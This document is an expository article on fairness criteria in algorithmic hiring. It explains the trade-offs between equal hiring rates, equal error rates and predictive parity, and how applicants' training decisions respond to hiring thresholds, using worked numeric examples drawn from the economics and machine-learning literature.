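# Equal treatment and equal outcomes in algorithmic hiring when applicants respond to the hiring rule

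## Hiring thresholds, error rates and two kinds of equality

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to find, score and screen job applicants. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average vacancy draws more than a hundred candidates. By one count, employers have more than 250 AI tools for personnel work to choose from. Some extract experience and skills from a CV. Others score a recorded video interview, or estimate a candidate's traits from a questionnaire or a short game. Very often the output is a number, and the employer takes forward the candidates who score high enough.

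Two research traditions have asked whether a hiring rule is fair to different groups of applicants, such as men and women. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (Patty and Penn 2022) compares them. Computer scientists who work on algorithmic fairness usually treat each applicant's skill as fixed and try to design a rule whose mistakes do not fall more heavily on one group. Economists who study statistical discrimination (unequal treatment that arises because an employer uses group membership as a clue to skill it cannot see) often let skill depend on a choice. People train if it seems worthwhile, which depends on whom employers hire. The hiring rule then affects how many people in each group become skilled, and a rule that looks fair when skill is treated as fixed may leave one group less skilled than the other.

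### A threshold and its two error rates

In Patty and Penn's hiring example, each applicant is either qualified, meaning able to do the job well, or unqualified. The employer cannot see this directly, so it uses a test scored from 0 to 100, on which qualified people tend to do better. It hires everyone who scores at or above the hiring threshold, or bar.

Because the test is imperfect, the employer turns away some qualified people who score poorly and hires some unqualified people who score well. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the employer hires, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it hires. A perfect test would give a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, while hiring at random would make the two rates equal. Raising the hiring threshold lowers both rates, and lowering it raises both, so the employer needs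 a better test to hire more of the qualified applicants without also hiring more of the unqualified ones.

In this example, two groups, A (advantaged) and D (disadvantaged), have 1,000 applicants each. Half of A is qualified but only 40% of D, perhaps because training costs members of D more. This share is the group's qualification rate, also called the "base rate" or "prevalence" in the field's papers. The test is equally accurate for both groups and the bar is the same, so the employer hires 75% of the qualified and 25% of the unqualified in each group.

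| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 400 |
| Unqualified | 500 | 600 |
| Qualified and hired (75%) | 375 | 300 |
| Unqualified and hired (25%) | 125 | 150 |
| All hired | 500 | 450 |
| Qualified share of the hired | 75% | 67% |
| All rejected | 500 | 550 |
| Qualified share of the rejected | 25% | 18% |

A qualified member of D is as likely to be hired here as a qualified member of A, and an unqualified member of D is as likely to be hired as an unqualified member of A. But D gets 50 fewer jobs than A, and the employer will find that a third of its recruits from D cannot do the work well, compared with a quarter of those from A.

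### Which rows ought to match

Whether this is fair depends on which rows of the table one thinks should be equal. Each choice has at least one name in the literature, and most have several.

Equal hiring rates (also called "demographic parity" or "statistical parity") require the employer to hire the same share of each group. The hiring rates in the table, 50% and 45%, fail this criterion. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) point out in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that one can check it without knowing who was really qualified, and that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for that reason. Fabris and colleagues connect the ratio of the two hiring rates with the 80% rule in US employment practice; here the ratio is 90%.

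Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two old objections to requiring equal hiring rates. First, an employer could meet the requirement by picking 500 people from A by careful testing and 500 from D by lottery, though it would then hire 200 qualified and 300 unqualified members of D. Second, an employer with a flawless test would violate the requirement, because it would hire the 500 qualified members of A and the 400 qualified members of D.

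Hardt and colleagues proposed equal error rates instead, meaning that every group should have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. They called this "equalised odds", and others call it "separation" or "error-rate balance". The figures in the table meet this condition. They also defined a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires only the same true positive rate, on the reasoning that the people with a claim to the job are those who can do it. A flawless test always satisfies both conditions. An employer whose test works badly for one group must either improve the test or give up some accuracy on the other group. Hardt and colleagues consider it an advantage that this burden falls on the employer.

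Calculating an error rate requires knowing who was qualified, but an employer does not learn how the people it rejected would have done. For the people it hired, it has supervisors' ratings. Fabris and colleagues note that stereotypes about women and black employees, among other things, can distort these ratings. An error rate in a real audit is therefore an estimate based on such records.

Equal predictive value, or "sufficiency", holds when hired applicants are equally likely to be qualified whatever their group, and the same is true of rejected applicants. "Predictive parity" often refers only to the condition on hired applicants. The figures in the table meet neither condition. Patty and Penn observe that a qualified applicant may care most about the true positive rate, which is that applicant's chance of being hired, whereas a firm may care most about the share of its recruits who are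 qualified. If that share differs by group, the firm also has a reason to keep distinguishing between employees by group when it decides promotions.

### Why no rule can satisfy them all

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, independently proved that, except in two special cases, no rule can make every row match.

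The occasion was a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend. Both statements were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. When the rates differ that much, some imbalance in error rates is unavoidable if a high-risk label is to mean the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

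When error rates are equal across groups, the share of hires who are qualified still depends on the share of applicants who are qualified. In group A, the odds that an applicant is qualified are 1 to 1. The employer hires 75% of qualified applicants and 25% of unqualified ones, which triples the odds to 3 to 1 among those hired, so 75% of them are qualified. In group D, the odds start at 2 to 3, and the same hiring rates triple them to 2 to 1, so 67% of those hired are qualified.

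Chouldechova writes the relation as an identity. Let p be the qualification rate, PPV the qualified share of the hired, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

For group D, this gives a false positive rate of 0.40/0.60 × 0.33/0.67 × 0.75 = 0.25, as expected. If the employer requires 75% of its recruits from D to be qualified, as in A, and still hires 75% of D's qualified applicants, the false positive rate in D must fall to about 17%, so an unqualified applicant from D is now less likely to be hired than an unqualified applicant from A.

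Even that leaves a difference among the rejected, of whom 17% are qualified in D and 25% in A. To equalise predictive value among both the hired and the rejected, the employer would have to hire only 300 people from D, 225 of them qualified. The true positive rate in D would then fall from 75% to 56%, so qualified members of D would be less likely to be hired.

Kleinberg and colleagues study the scores before anyone applies a threshold. They require that a score of, say, 0.7 correspond to a 70% chance of being qualified in each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. These three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal qualification rates. Even for the conditions to hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the qualification rates nearly equal. The proof applies to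 a panel of human interviewers as much as to software, because it doesn't restrict how the scores are produced.

With perfect prediction, everyone hired is qualified and everyone rejected is unqualified, whatever the groups' qualification rates. If only the hired are compared, it is enough that the employer never hires an unqualified person. All its recruits from both groups are then qualified, however many qualified applicants it rejects, though the share of qualified people among the rejected would still differ between the groups. The other exception is when the groups have equal qualification rates. Equal error rates then give both groups the same share of qualified people among the hired, and likewise among the rejected.

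Equal hiring rates also conflict with the other criteria. A group's hiring rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the group's qualification rate. If A and D have equal error rates, the gap between their hiring rates is therefore the difference in their qualification rates times (TPR − FPR). Here that is 0.10 × 0.50, the five points in the table. When qualification rates differ, the gap closes only if TPR equals FPR, which means the rule hires qualified and unqualified applicants at the same rate, as a lottery would. Bargh and colleagues also show graphically that equal hiring rates and equal error rates together require equal qualification rates or a random rule.

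*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) covers all three pairs in one theorem. Equal hiring rates and equal predictive value are the strictest pair, because no test, not even a flawless one, satisfies both when qualification rates differ.

### When the skills are no longer fixed

All of this assumes that the 500 and the 400 are fixed, whatever hiring rule the employer uses. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, identify this as the central assumption behind the impossibility results. If applicants' behaviour responds to the rule, a rule might bring about the second exception, equal qualification rates.

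Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, had made the same observation and based a set of definitions on it. They describe a labour market with slow turnover, where older workers retire and new ones consider the hiring rule when deciding how much to train. Eventually, everyone in the workforce has made that decision under the rule. An applicant's response is whatever they change because of the rule, above all whether they train. Somerstep and colleagues measure fairness after this response.

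They define two goals. Equality of responses holds when the groups have the same qualification rate after responding to the rule. Equality of treatment holds when the groups have equal hiring rates, equal error rates and equal predictive value for both hired and rejected applicants, all measured after the response. The word "treatment" may mislead, because the definition compares rates, not thresholds. An employer with a different threshold for each group could in principle meet it, and one with a single threshold could fail to.

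Somerstep and colleagues prove that a rule achieves both goals exactly when skill and decision are jointly independent of group. This means that groups A and D have the same proportions of applicants who are qualified and hired, qualified and rejected, unqualified and hired, and unqualified and rejected. In the example, if A's figures stayed the same, D's figures for these four outcomes would have to change from 300, 100, 150 and 450 to 375, 125, 125 and 375.

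One of the two goals is in fact redundant, as a single line of arithmetic shows:

qualification rate = hiring rate × qualified share of the hired + rejection rate × qualified share of the rejected.

For A this is 0.50 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.50, and for D it is 0.45 × 0.67 + 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.40. Equality of treatment makes every term on the right the same in both groups, so the left side must be the same too. An employer that achieves full equality of treatment has achieved equality of responses along the way. (The same line explains why Smola and Smola's strictest pair has no way out.)

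The converse does not hold, because two groups can be equally skilled and still be treated differently. Suppose D has caught up and both groups have 500 qualified members, but the employer holds D to a higher bar, hiring 60% of its qualified members and 15% of its unqualified ones. The employer then hires 375 people from D and 500 from A.

Equality of responses is therefore compatible with equality of treatment in the full sense. It conflicts with the partial forms of equal treatment that employers and courts mostly have in mind, such as equal error rates, equal opportunity, or one bar for everybody. If the table is read as showing where the two groups settle after responding to the rule, D is still ten points behind in skill, even though both groups face the same bar and have the same error rates. Equal error rates do not push the two qualification rates together, so an employer that wants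 to close the gap may have to give D a different rule.

In this example, a common threshold produces equal error rates only because the test is equally accurate for both groups. If the test were noisier for D, a common threshold would produce different error rates for the two groups. Hardt and colleagues' method equalises error rates by using group-specific thresholds and sometimes randomising some decisions.

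### Equal hires and equal skills

Researchers use "equal outcomes" in confusingly different ways. Patty and Penn describe equal hiring rates as one classic notion of equality of outcomes, yet in their notation an applicant's "outcome" is whether they are qualified, not whether they are hired. Fabris and colleagues put hiring rates and true positive rates under "outcome fairness". Somerstep and colleagues use "equality of outcomes" for any long-run quantity that is the same in every group, including hires and skills.

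Equality between groups usually means equal hires or equal skills, and either can exist without the other. Suppose the employer in the table lowers the bar for D until it hires 80% of the qualified members and 30% of the unqualified. It then hires 320 qualified and 180 unqualified members of D, for a total of 500, the same as for A. But the number of qualified members of D is still 400, and the example doesn't show whether the lower bar will lead more or fewer members of D to train. In the case where D had caught up in skills but faced a stricter bar, it got 125 fewer jobs than A.

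Equal hires are also much easier to verify than equal skills. An employer that knows who belongs to which group can count hires in its records. It cannot verify equal skills this way because it sees scores, not qualifications, and a lower average score for D may reflect a difference in skill or a test that underrates D.

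## How a hiring threshold changes the return to training

The standard account of how skills respond to a hiring rule is an economic model from Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). Employers set a bar for each group, and people consider that bar when deciding whether to train. The original model describes employers choosing which of their existing workers get a more demanding and better-paid job, but the reasoning also applies to hiring.

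### The decision to train

At the start, nobody is qualified. Each applicant has a training cost, which varies from person to person, and decides whether to train. Those who train become qualified. All applicants then meet an employer, who sees their group and a noisy score and decides whether to hire them. Coate and Loury define training broadly. It can include working hard at school or learning good manners and work habits, so the cost is often effort rather than money. The wage stands for everything an applicant gains over time by getting the job. Coate and Loury hold it fixed and equal for both groups.

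An applicant who trains gets the job with a probability equal to the true positive rate, and bears the cost whether or not the job comes through. An applicant who does not train still has a chance, equal to the false positive rate. If w is the wage and c the training cost, training yields w × TPR − c on average and not training yields w × FPR. Training is therefore worthwhile when

c < w × (TPR − FPR).

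The right-hand side is the return to training, and the share of a group that trains is the share whose cost is below that return. Error rates measure accuracy when skills are fixed, but when applicants can choose whether to train, error rates also affect their incentive to do so. Patty and Penn conclude that if error rates differ between groups, the groups may also differ in how many members acquire the skill.

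Take the test from the earlier example and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. Among qualified people the density of scores at x is 2x, so high scores are common. Among unqualified people it is 2(1 − x), so high scores are rare. With the bar at t, the employer hires a share 1 − t² of the qualified and (1 − t)² of the unqualified. A bar of 0.5 gives 75% and 25%, the same rates as before. If the wage is 1, the return to training is

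(1 − t²) − (1 − t)² = 2t(1 − t).

| Bar | Qualified hired | Unqualified hired | Return to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 64% | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 4% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Someone whose training cost is 0.4 will train if the bar is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8 or 0.2.

### Why strict and lenient bars both discourage training

Training raises an applicant's chance of getting the job by 32 percentage points whether the hiring threshold is 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.8, the chance rises from 4% to 36%, so nearly two in three applicants who pay for training are still rejected. At 0.2, it rises from 64% to 96%, so most applicants who train would have been hired anyway.

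The return has a single peak in between because raising the bar slightly shuts out only the people whose scores fall just short of the new bar. If those scores are more common among the unqualified, the false positive rate falls by more than the true positive rate, and the return to training rises. If they are more common among the qualified, the return falls. Coate and Loury show that the return has this single peak whenever a higher score is better evidence of qualification than a lower one. The peak is at the score equally common among qualified and unqualified people, here 0.5.

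Whether lowering the bar makes a group more or less skilled depends on where the bar started. In the earlier case, the employer lowered the bar for D until it hired 80% of D's qualified applicants and 30% of its unqualified ones. The return to training is then 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, the same as before the change. D gets more jobs, and about as many of its members train, because the return changes little near its peak.

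Because the return to training rises and then falls as the bar goes up, two groups can face very different bars and still train at the same rate. Suppose that training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the share of people who train equals the return. (At a bar of 0.5 this gives the 50% in group A. The 40% in D would require higher costs.) If two groups with these costs face bars of 0.2 and 0.8, 32% of each group train. This satisfies equality of responses, yet the employer hires 74% of the group with the lower bar and 14% of the group with the higher one. Of those hired, 41% are qualified in the first group and 81% in the second.

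### How the employer sets the bar

So far the bar has come from nowhere. In the model, employers choose it to maximise profit, given what they believe about each group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, a survey of this literature, derive the choice from Bayes' rule. The employer starts with the odds that a member of the group is qualified, and multiplies them by how much more common the applicant's score is among qualified people than among unqualified ones. It hires if the resulting odds are at least as high as the loss from a bad hire divided by the gain from a good one. If p is the share of the group that the employer believes to be qualified, the condition in the running example is

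p/(1 − p) × x/(1 − x) ≥ loss/gain.

When a bad hire costs as much as a good hire earns, this simplifies to x ≥ 1 − p. An employer who thinks half of a group is qualified sets the threshold at 0.5, and one who thinks a fifth is qualified sets it at 0.8. Only the first employer would hire an applicant from that group with a score of 0.6.

Fang and Moro point out that someone who trains improves their own prospects and also, very slightly, the employer's opinion of everyone else in the group. People don't consider this benefit to others when deciding whether to train, so a group can end up with less training than would suit its members.

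The employer's belief about how many people in a group train determines the bar, and the bar determines how many actually train. When the belief matches the result, the market is in a steady state, because neither the employer nor the applicants have a reason to change what they are doing. In the running example, with evenly spread training costs and equal gains and losses, an employer who believes that half the group trains sets a bar of 0.5, and half the group then trains.

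An employer who wrongly believes that only 20% of this group is qualified will soon correct its belief. It sets the bar at 0.8, and 32% train. Once it notices, it lowers the bar to 0.68, after which 44% train, then 49%, and so on towards half. The belief that nobody is qualified does confirm itself, since an employer who hires nobody gives nobody a reason to train. But if the employer thinks that even 1% are qualified, it hires the few applicants who score 0.99 or more, which is enough to make 2% train, and the share who train then rises towards half as well. The group recovers in this example because unqualified people hardly ever get the very best scores, so an employer who thinks very few are qualified still hires somebody.

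### A gap between identical groups

The process can get stuck when the test is cruder. *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) restates Coate and Loury's model for a firm whose beliefs come from a machine-learning algorithm. In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, the test gives only two scores, high and low. Two thirds of qualified people and one third of unqualified people score high. The wage is 1, and a bad hire again costs as much as a good hire earns, so the employer hires any applicant who is more likely than not to be qualified.

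One person in six would train even if the return to training were zero, perhaps because they enjoy it. If the employer hires everyone with a high score, the return is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and half of the group trains. This is true of both groups because they have the same costs and take the same test. The table gives each group 1,800 applicants so that the counts are whole numbers.

| | Group A | Group D |
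|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 900 | 300 |
| Qualified with a high score | 600 | 200 |
| Unqualified with a high score | 300 | 500 |
| Qualified share of high scorers | 2/3 | 2/7 |
| Qualified share of low scorers | 1/3 | 1/11 |
| Hired | 900 | 0 |

In group A, a high scorer is probably qualified, so the employer hires high scorers, and that keeps half of the group training. In group D, even a high scorer is probably unqualified, so the employer hires no one, and only the sixth of the group who would train anyway do so. The employer's estimates are already correct for both groups, so more data or a better algorithm would not change its decisions.

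The employer would start hiring high scorers from group D if it believed that more than a third of the group was qualified, because a high scorer would then be more likely than not to be qualified. In fact a sixth of the group is qualified, so the employer's estimate would have to be more than double the true share before it changed its hiring. Coate and Loury think that only beliefs that survive small errors in this way are likely to support lasting discrimination.

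Too much optimism would not help group D either. If an employer believed that more than two thirds of the group was qualified, it would hire even the low scorers. Everyone would get the job, so nobody would gain by training, and the share of qualified people would fall back to one sixth.

Coate and Loury prove that such gaps can arise under more general conditions than those in this example. If no score proves whether an applicant is trained, and nobody trains without a benefit from it, there are at least two self-confirming beliefs above zero whenever the wage is high enough, or a good hire is valuable enough compared with the cost of a bad one. Groups can end up unequal even if they differ only in what employers believe about them. Coate and Loury add that it is a mistake to attribute the resulting inequality to an inherent limitation of the less skilled group.

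If group D moved to the state that group A is in, its members would get jobs and the employer would profit from hiring them. A would lose nothing, because in this model what happens to one group has no effect on the other. Fang and Moro therefore describe the gap as a coordination failure. That conclusion depends on wages being fixed and on each worker's output being independent of everyone else's. Fang and Moro also discuss a model by Moro and Norman in which firms need both skilled and simple work and compete for workers. In that model, when more members of one group train, skilled work becomes less scarce and less valuable, which weakens the other group's reason to train, so the two groups' interests can conflict.

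### Employers that react and employers that anticipate

Coate and Loury argue that a single employer who understood this could not close the gap by starting to hire D's high scorers. People train before they know which employer they will meet, so when there are many firms, one firm's threshold has almost no effect on their decision to train. Coate and Loury make an exception for a firm whose employees acquire their skills in their first years there, in the hope of promotion. Such a firm could try different promotion standards to test whether its beliefs about a group are justified.

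Suppose an employer is large enough for its hiring threshold to affect who trains. In the two-score example, hiring D's high scorers would at first bring in 200 qualified people and 500 unqualified ones, for a loss of 300. Once later applicants had responded to the rule, it would bring in 600 qualified and 300 unqualified people, for a profit of 300 on every further 1,800 applicants. An employer that considers only D's current skills will never take the initial loss to earn the later profit.

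Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, study this difference in general. The reacting employer, whose policy they call "stable", sets the best bar for the current workforce and keeps resetting it as the workforce changes, until both settle. A firm that retrains its scoring model on each new batch of applicants behaves like this. The anticipating employer, whose policy they call "optimal", works out how many people would train at each possible bar, then chooses the most profitable one.

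In the continuous example, suppose a good hire now earns the employer 5 and a bad hire costs it 1, with the wage and training costs unchanged.

| | Reacting employer | Anticipating employer |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Qualified applicants | 38% | 49% |
| Applicants hired | 70% | 57% |
| Employer's profit per applicant | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Applicants' average gain after training costs | 0.63 | 0.46 |

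Bad hires cost little here, so the reacting employer sets a low threshold, which discourages training. The anticipating employer gives up some good hires today to get a better pool of applicants. It makes 30% more profit and more people become skilled, but applicants as a whole are worse off because fewer get jobs and more have paid for training.

Somerstep and colleagues prove the results on profit and skills for the Coate and Loury model, provided that the test distinguishes qualified from unqualified people imperfectly and a good hire is worth enough relative to the cost of a bad one. The anticipating employer then always ends up with more qualified applicants than the reacting one. If wages are also high, its profit is larger by at least a fixed proportion, which depends on how well the test tells applicants apart. If wages are low, the gain in profit may be small. They illustrate the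 results with the extreme case in which a bad hire costs nothing. The reacting employer then hires everybody, so nobody trains and it earns nothing.

Their theorems about gaps between groups are more striking, but the conditions are also harder to meet. They assume that some hiring threshold separates qualified from unqualified people almost perfectly. An anticipating employer then profits from getting nearly everyone in both groups to train, and the skill gap nearly disappears. A reacting employer has no such motive and may end up with a large skill gap between otherwise identical groups.

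They then tested how well these results held in simulated markets with more realistic features, such as skill that varies continuously. In the simulations with two groups, competition between employers set wages, and the groups had different training costs. Anticipating employers still made more profit than reacting employers, and in most settings workers were still more skilled. But workers were worse off on average, and inequality between the groups did not change appreciably. Because the two-group simulations changed several assumptions at once, it is hard to tell which change explains why the earlier result no longer held. Unequal training costs are an obvious possible explanation, because the theorems on gaps assume that both groups have the same costs.

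The loss to workers is probably less general than it appears in the simulations. In the Coate and Loury model, a lower bar always benefits applicants as a whole, since it improves everyone's chances at the same wage. They lose if anticipating their responses leads the employer to raise a lenient bar, as in the table, and gain if it leads the employer to lower an overly strict one, as it would for group D in the two-score example.

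In either case, the anticipating employer needs to know how people will respond to the threshold it sets. Somerstep and colleagues assume that it knows this exactly for any threshold, and they describe learning it from experience as an open problem. A firm's hiring records show how people responded to the thresholds it has used, but they may not show how people would respond to a very different one.

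### Arrow and Phelps

The idea that an employer's beliefs can produce the facts that justify them goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow. In his 1973 model, the groups differ in pay. Employers spend money testing candidates for skilled work and pay the skilled wage only to those who pass. Suppose a skilled worker produces 10 and each test costs 1. If half of a group is skilled, finding a skilled worker takes two tests on average, so an employer can pay 8 and break even. If only a quarter is skilled, it takes four tests and the wage falls to 6, which gives that group less reason to train. In Coate and Loury's model, the groups differ in their chance of getting the better job instead of in pay. They made this change on the grounds that unequal pay for the same work is flagrantly illegal and fairly easy to detect.

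Edmund Phelps had offered another explanation a year earlier, and authors often cite the two as if they had proposed the same thing. Phelps took the difference between the groups as given. In his model, the employer estimates an applicant's skill by averaging the applicant's score with the group's average score, and gives the group average more weight when the test is noisier. With equal weights and group averages of 60 and 50, two applicants who both score 70, one from each group, get estimates of 65 and 60. Phelps also considered groups that have the same average skill but whose scores differ in reliability.

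Phelps's approach does not explain why the groups differ. Arrow's explains how a gap between identical groups can last but, as Fang and Moro acknowledge, not which group ends up behind. Most such models implicitly attribute that to history. Patty and Penn find it unsatisfying that such models don't explain why employers and workers should attach any meaning to a trait that has no bearing on the job.

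Whether equal treatment can conflict with equal skills depends on whether Arrow or Phelps is right. If the gap is the kind Arrow described, there is no conflict. If the employers in the two-score example hired high scorers from both groups, half of each group would train, and A and D would have the same skills under the same rule. If the groups differ before any employer sets a hiring threshold, as Phelps assumed, the conflict can remain.

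## Why equal error rates leave unequal skills when training costs differ

Suppose training costs members of D more than members of A, perhaps because they live further from a college or have less money to live on while they study. The test is still equally accurate for both groups, and the wage is still 1 for everyone.

Equal error rates give both groups the same return to training. If fewer members of group D have training costs below that return, fewer of them train.

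In the running example, training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 1.25 in group D. With a common bar of 0.5, the return is 0.50. Half of A can train for less than that, but only 40% of D can (0.50/1.25), which gives the 500 and 400 qualified applicants in the first table. Changing the common bar does not help, because D always trains at four fifths of A's rate. At a bar of 0.8, for instance, 32% of A and 26% of D train, and the gap is smaller than at 0.5 only because fewer people in both groups train.

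### Lower starting skills and higher costs

Somerstep and colleagues prove a version of this for a labour market in which skill is a matter of degree. Each worker starts at a skill level s, and workers with higher skill are more likely to be qualified. Raising skill to s′ costs a worker (c/2)(s′ − s)², so each further step costs more than the last. The employer sees one noisy score for each worker and hires everyone whose score is above a threshold.

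Their Theorem 3.2 assumes that the wage is the same for everyone, that the score is equally accurate for both groups, and that c is large enough for each worker to have a single best choice. It also assumes that the groups differ in exactly one way. Either group A starts with higher skills, meaning that a larger share of A is above any given skill level, or the groups start with equal skills and c is lower for A.

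Under either disparity, a group-blind rule cannot bring the two groups to the same qualification rate. The theorem also shows that an employer that equalizes error rates must use a group-blind rule, because when the score is equally accurate for both groups, different cutoffs produce different error rates. Equal error rates therefore leave the groups with unequal skills.

The proof turns on how skill affects a worker's chance of getting the job. If q is the worker's chance of being qualified, the employer hires that worker with probability

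FPR + q × (TPR − FPR).

Under a common rule, each extra point of q is worth the same to workers in either group. Workers keep improving until the next step would cost more than it earns, so those with a higher c stop sooner. Those who start lower must improve more to reach any given level, and because each step costs more than the last, they also stop at a lower level.

The return in the running example is 0.50. If c is 0.1 and q follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, a worker who starts with a 50% chance of being qualified trains up to 73%, and one who starts at 38% trains up to 65%. The gap narrows from 12 points to 8. If both start at 50% but c is 0.125 for one of them, that worker reaches 70% and the other reaches 73%.

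The condition that c be large is mostly a convenience, because with quadratic costs a worker who starts behind never overtakes one who starts ahead, however cheap training is. The assumption that costs are quadratic matters more. Suppose the only training is a flat-fee course that gives anyone who takes it an 80% chance of being qualified. With a return of 0.50, the course is worth 0.10 to someone who starts at 60% and 0.20 to someone who starts at 40%. If the fee is 0.15, only the second person takes it and ends up ahead. If the fee is 0.08, both take it, and using the same hiring bar for everyone leaves them equally skilled. A short licensing course might work like this, though years of schooling probably don't.

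### Full equality when nobody trains

Somerstep and colleagues also get a starker result in the original Coate and Loury model, where people either train or don't. In Proposition B.2, they keep the equal wage and the equally accurate test, and assume that training costs are unbounded and ordered. Costs are ordered if, for any positive amount, a larger share of A than of D can train for less. Under these assumptions, an employer can achieve full equality of treatment only if nobody in either group trains.

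Full equality of treatment includes equal error rates, so both groups face the same return to training. It also implies equal qualification rates. With ordered costs, any return above zero would lead a larger share of A than of D to train, so the return must be zero. In the running example, this means a bar of 0 or 1, so the employer hires everyone or no one.

When costs are unbounded, some people find training too expensive at any wage. In the running example, though, no one's cost exceeds 1.25. If the wage rose to 2.5, a bar of 0.5 would give a return of 1.25, and everyone in both groups would train. But an employer that knows every applicant is qualified has no reason to reject anyone, and once it hires everyone, the return falls to zero. To keep both groups fully skilled, it would have to keep rejecting a quarter of its applicants despite knowing they were all qualified.

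The assumption about how the two groups' costs are ordered matters more. It is a standard way to represent a structural disadvantage, but Penn and Patty show that if the two cost distributions cross, equal shares of both groups train at some common return.

### Levelling up and levelling down

With ordered costs, an employer that wants equal skills must give D a higher return than A. In the running example, D's return must be 1.25 times A's. No bar gives a return above 0.50, so no bar can get more than 40% of D to train. A more complex rule based on the score would not help, because Penn (2025) shows in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* that any rule that rewards training gives the same return as some bar.

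If the employer starts from a common bar of 0.5, the skilled share of A must therefore fall from 50% to 40% for skills to be equal. This requires lowering A's return to 0.40 by setting A's bar at either about 0.28 or about 0.72, on either side of the bar where the return peaks.

| | Bar for A | Bar for D | A qualified | D qualified | A hired | D hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common bar of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 45% |
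| Lenient bar for A | 0.28 | 0.50 | 40% | 40% | 68% | 45% |
| Strict bar for A | 0.72 | 0.50 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 45% |
| Common strict bar | 0.72 | 0.72 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 20% |
| Common lenient bar | 0.28 | 0.28 | 40% | 32% | 68% | 65% |

Changing A's bar from 0.5 to either 0.28 or 0.72 equalizes the groups' skills by reducing the number of qualified people in A by 100, without adding any in D. The strict bar (0.72) lowers the average gain of A's members, after training costs, from 0.38 to 0.16. The lenient bar (0.28) raises it to 0.60, because more of them get jobs and fewer pay for training. But the lenient bar leaves the employer worse off, since 46% of its recruits from A cannot do the work well.

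Now suppose the employer starts with a common bar of 0.72, where 40% of A and 32% of D are qualified. Lowering D's bar to 0.5 raises the qualified share of D to 40%, leaves A's unchanged, and increases the share of D hired from 20% to 45%. This equalizes skills by raising D's. But an employer who starts with a common bar of 0.5 and equalizes skills by lowering A's ends up with the same bars, 0.72 for A and 0.5 for D. We therefore cannot tell from the two bars alone whether the disadvantaged group gained or the advantaged group lost.

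If a bad hire cost an employer about one and a half times what a good hire earns it, an employer limited to one bar would set it at 0.72. Counting a good hire as 1, it would then make about 76 from every 1,000 applicants in D. If it lowers D's bar to 0.5, it loses about 10 at first, because D's skills have not yet changed. After later applicants have responded, it makes 79. Equalising skills would cost this employer little in the long run, but it would still have an incentive to raise D's bar again. With 40% of D qualified, the most profitable bar for current applicants is 0.69, and raising D's bar to that level would reopen the skills gap.

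Levelling up can also hurt the group it is meant to help. If both groups start with a bar of 0.28, the employer must raise D's bar to 0.5 for D to catch up with A. This raises the share of D that is qualified from 32% to 40%, but it lowers the share hired from 65% to 45% and the average gain of D's members from 0.59 to 0.35.

In this example, D can catch up without A losing skill if the common bar is at most 0.28 or at least 0.72. Between those values, A is more skilled than D can ever be, so equalizing skills would require lowering A's. This range widens as the difference in costs grows. If D's costs ran up to 2, at most 25% of D could be skilled, and the range would run from 0.15 to 0.85.

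### An employer that wants the most skilled people

Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, asked which rule a designer would choose in order to influence behaviour. In their example, a court sees noisy evidence about each person and convicts when the evidence is strong enough. People decide whether to commit crimes partly by comparing the expected punishment with what they could earn legally, and legal opportunities differ between groups. The court wants to minimise overall crime.

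They note that the model also applies to employment. People then choose whether to train instead of whether to obey the law, and the designer wants as many qualified people as possible across both groups. If the test is equally accurate for both groups, the designer chooses equal error rates.

More people train when the return is higher, so the designer should give each group the highest return it can. The bar that does this depends on the test and not on training costs, so in the running example it is 0.5 for both groups. Training costs determine how many people train in response to that bar.

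The same reasoning explains why the skill gap persists. The designer counts qualified people without regard to group, and a bar of 0.5 gives each group as many as it can have. That makes 900 qualified people out of 2,000, whereas equal skills would allow at most 800. Jung and colleagues prove that closing the gap lowers the total unless the test is sufficiently more accurate for the disadvantaged group. In this example, equal skills could produce as many qualified people as equal returns do only if the employer could offer D a return of at least 0.56. If the highest return it could offer D were 0.625, the rule that maximises the total would make both groups 50% qualified.

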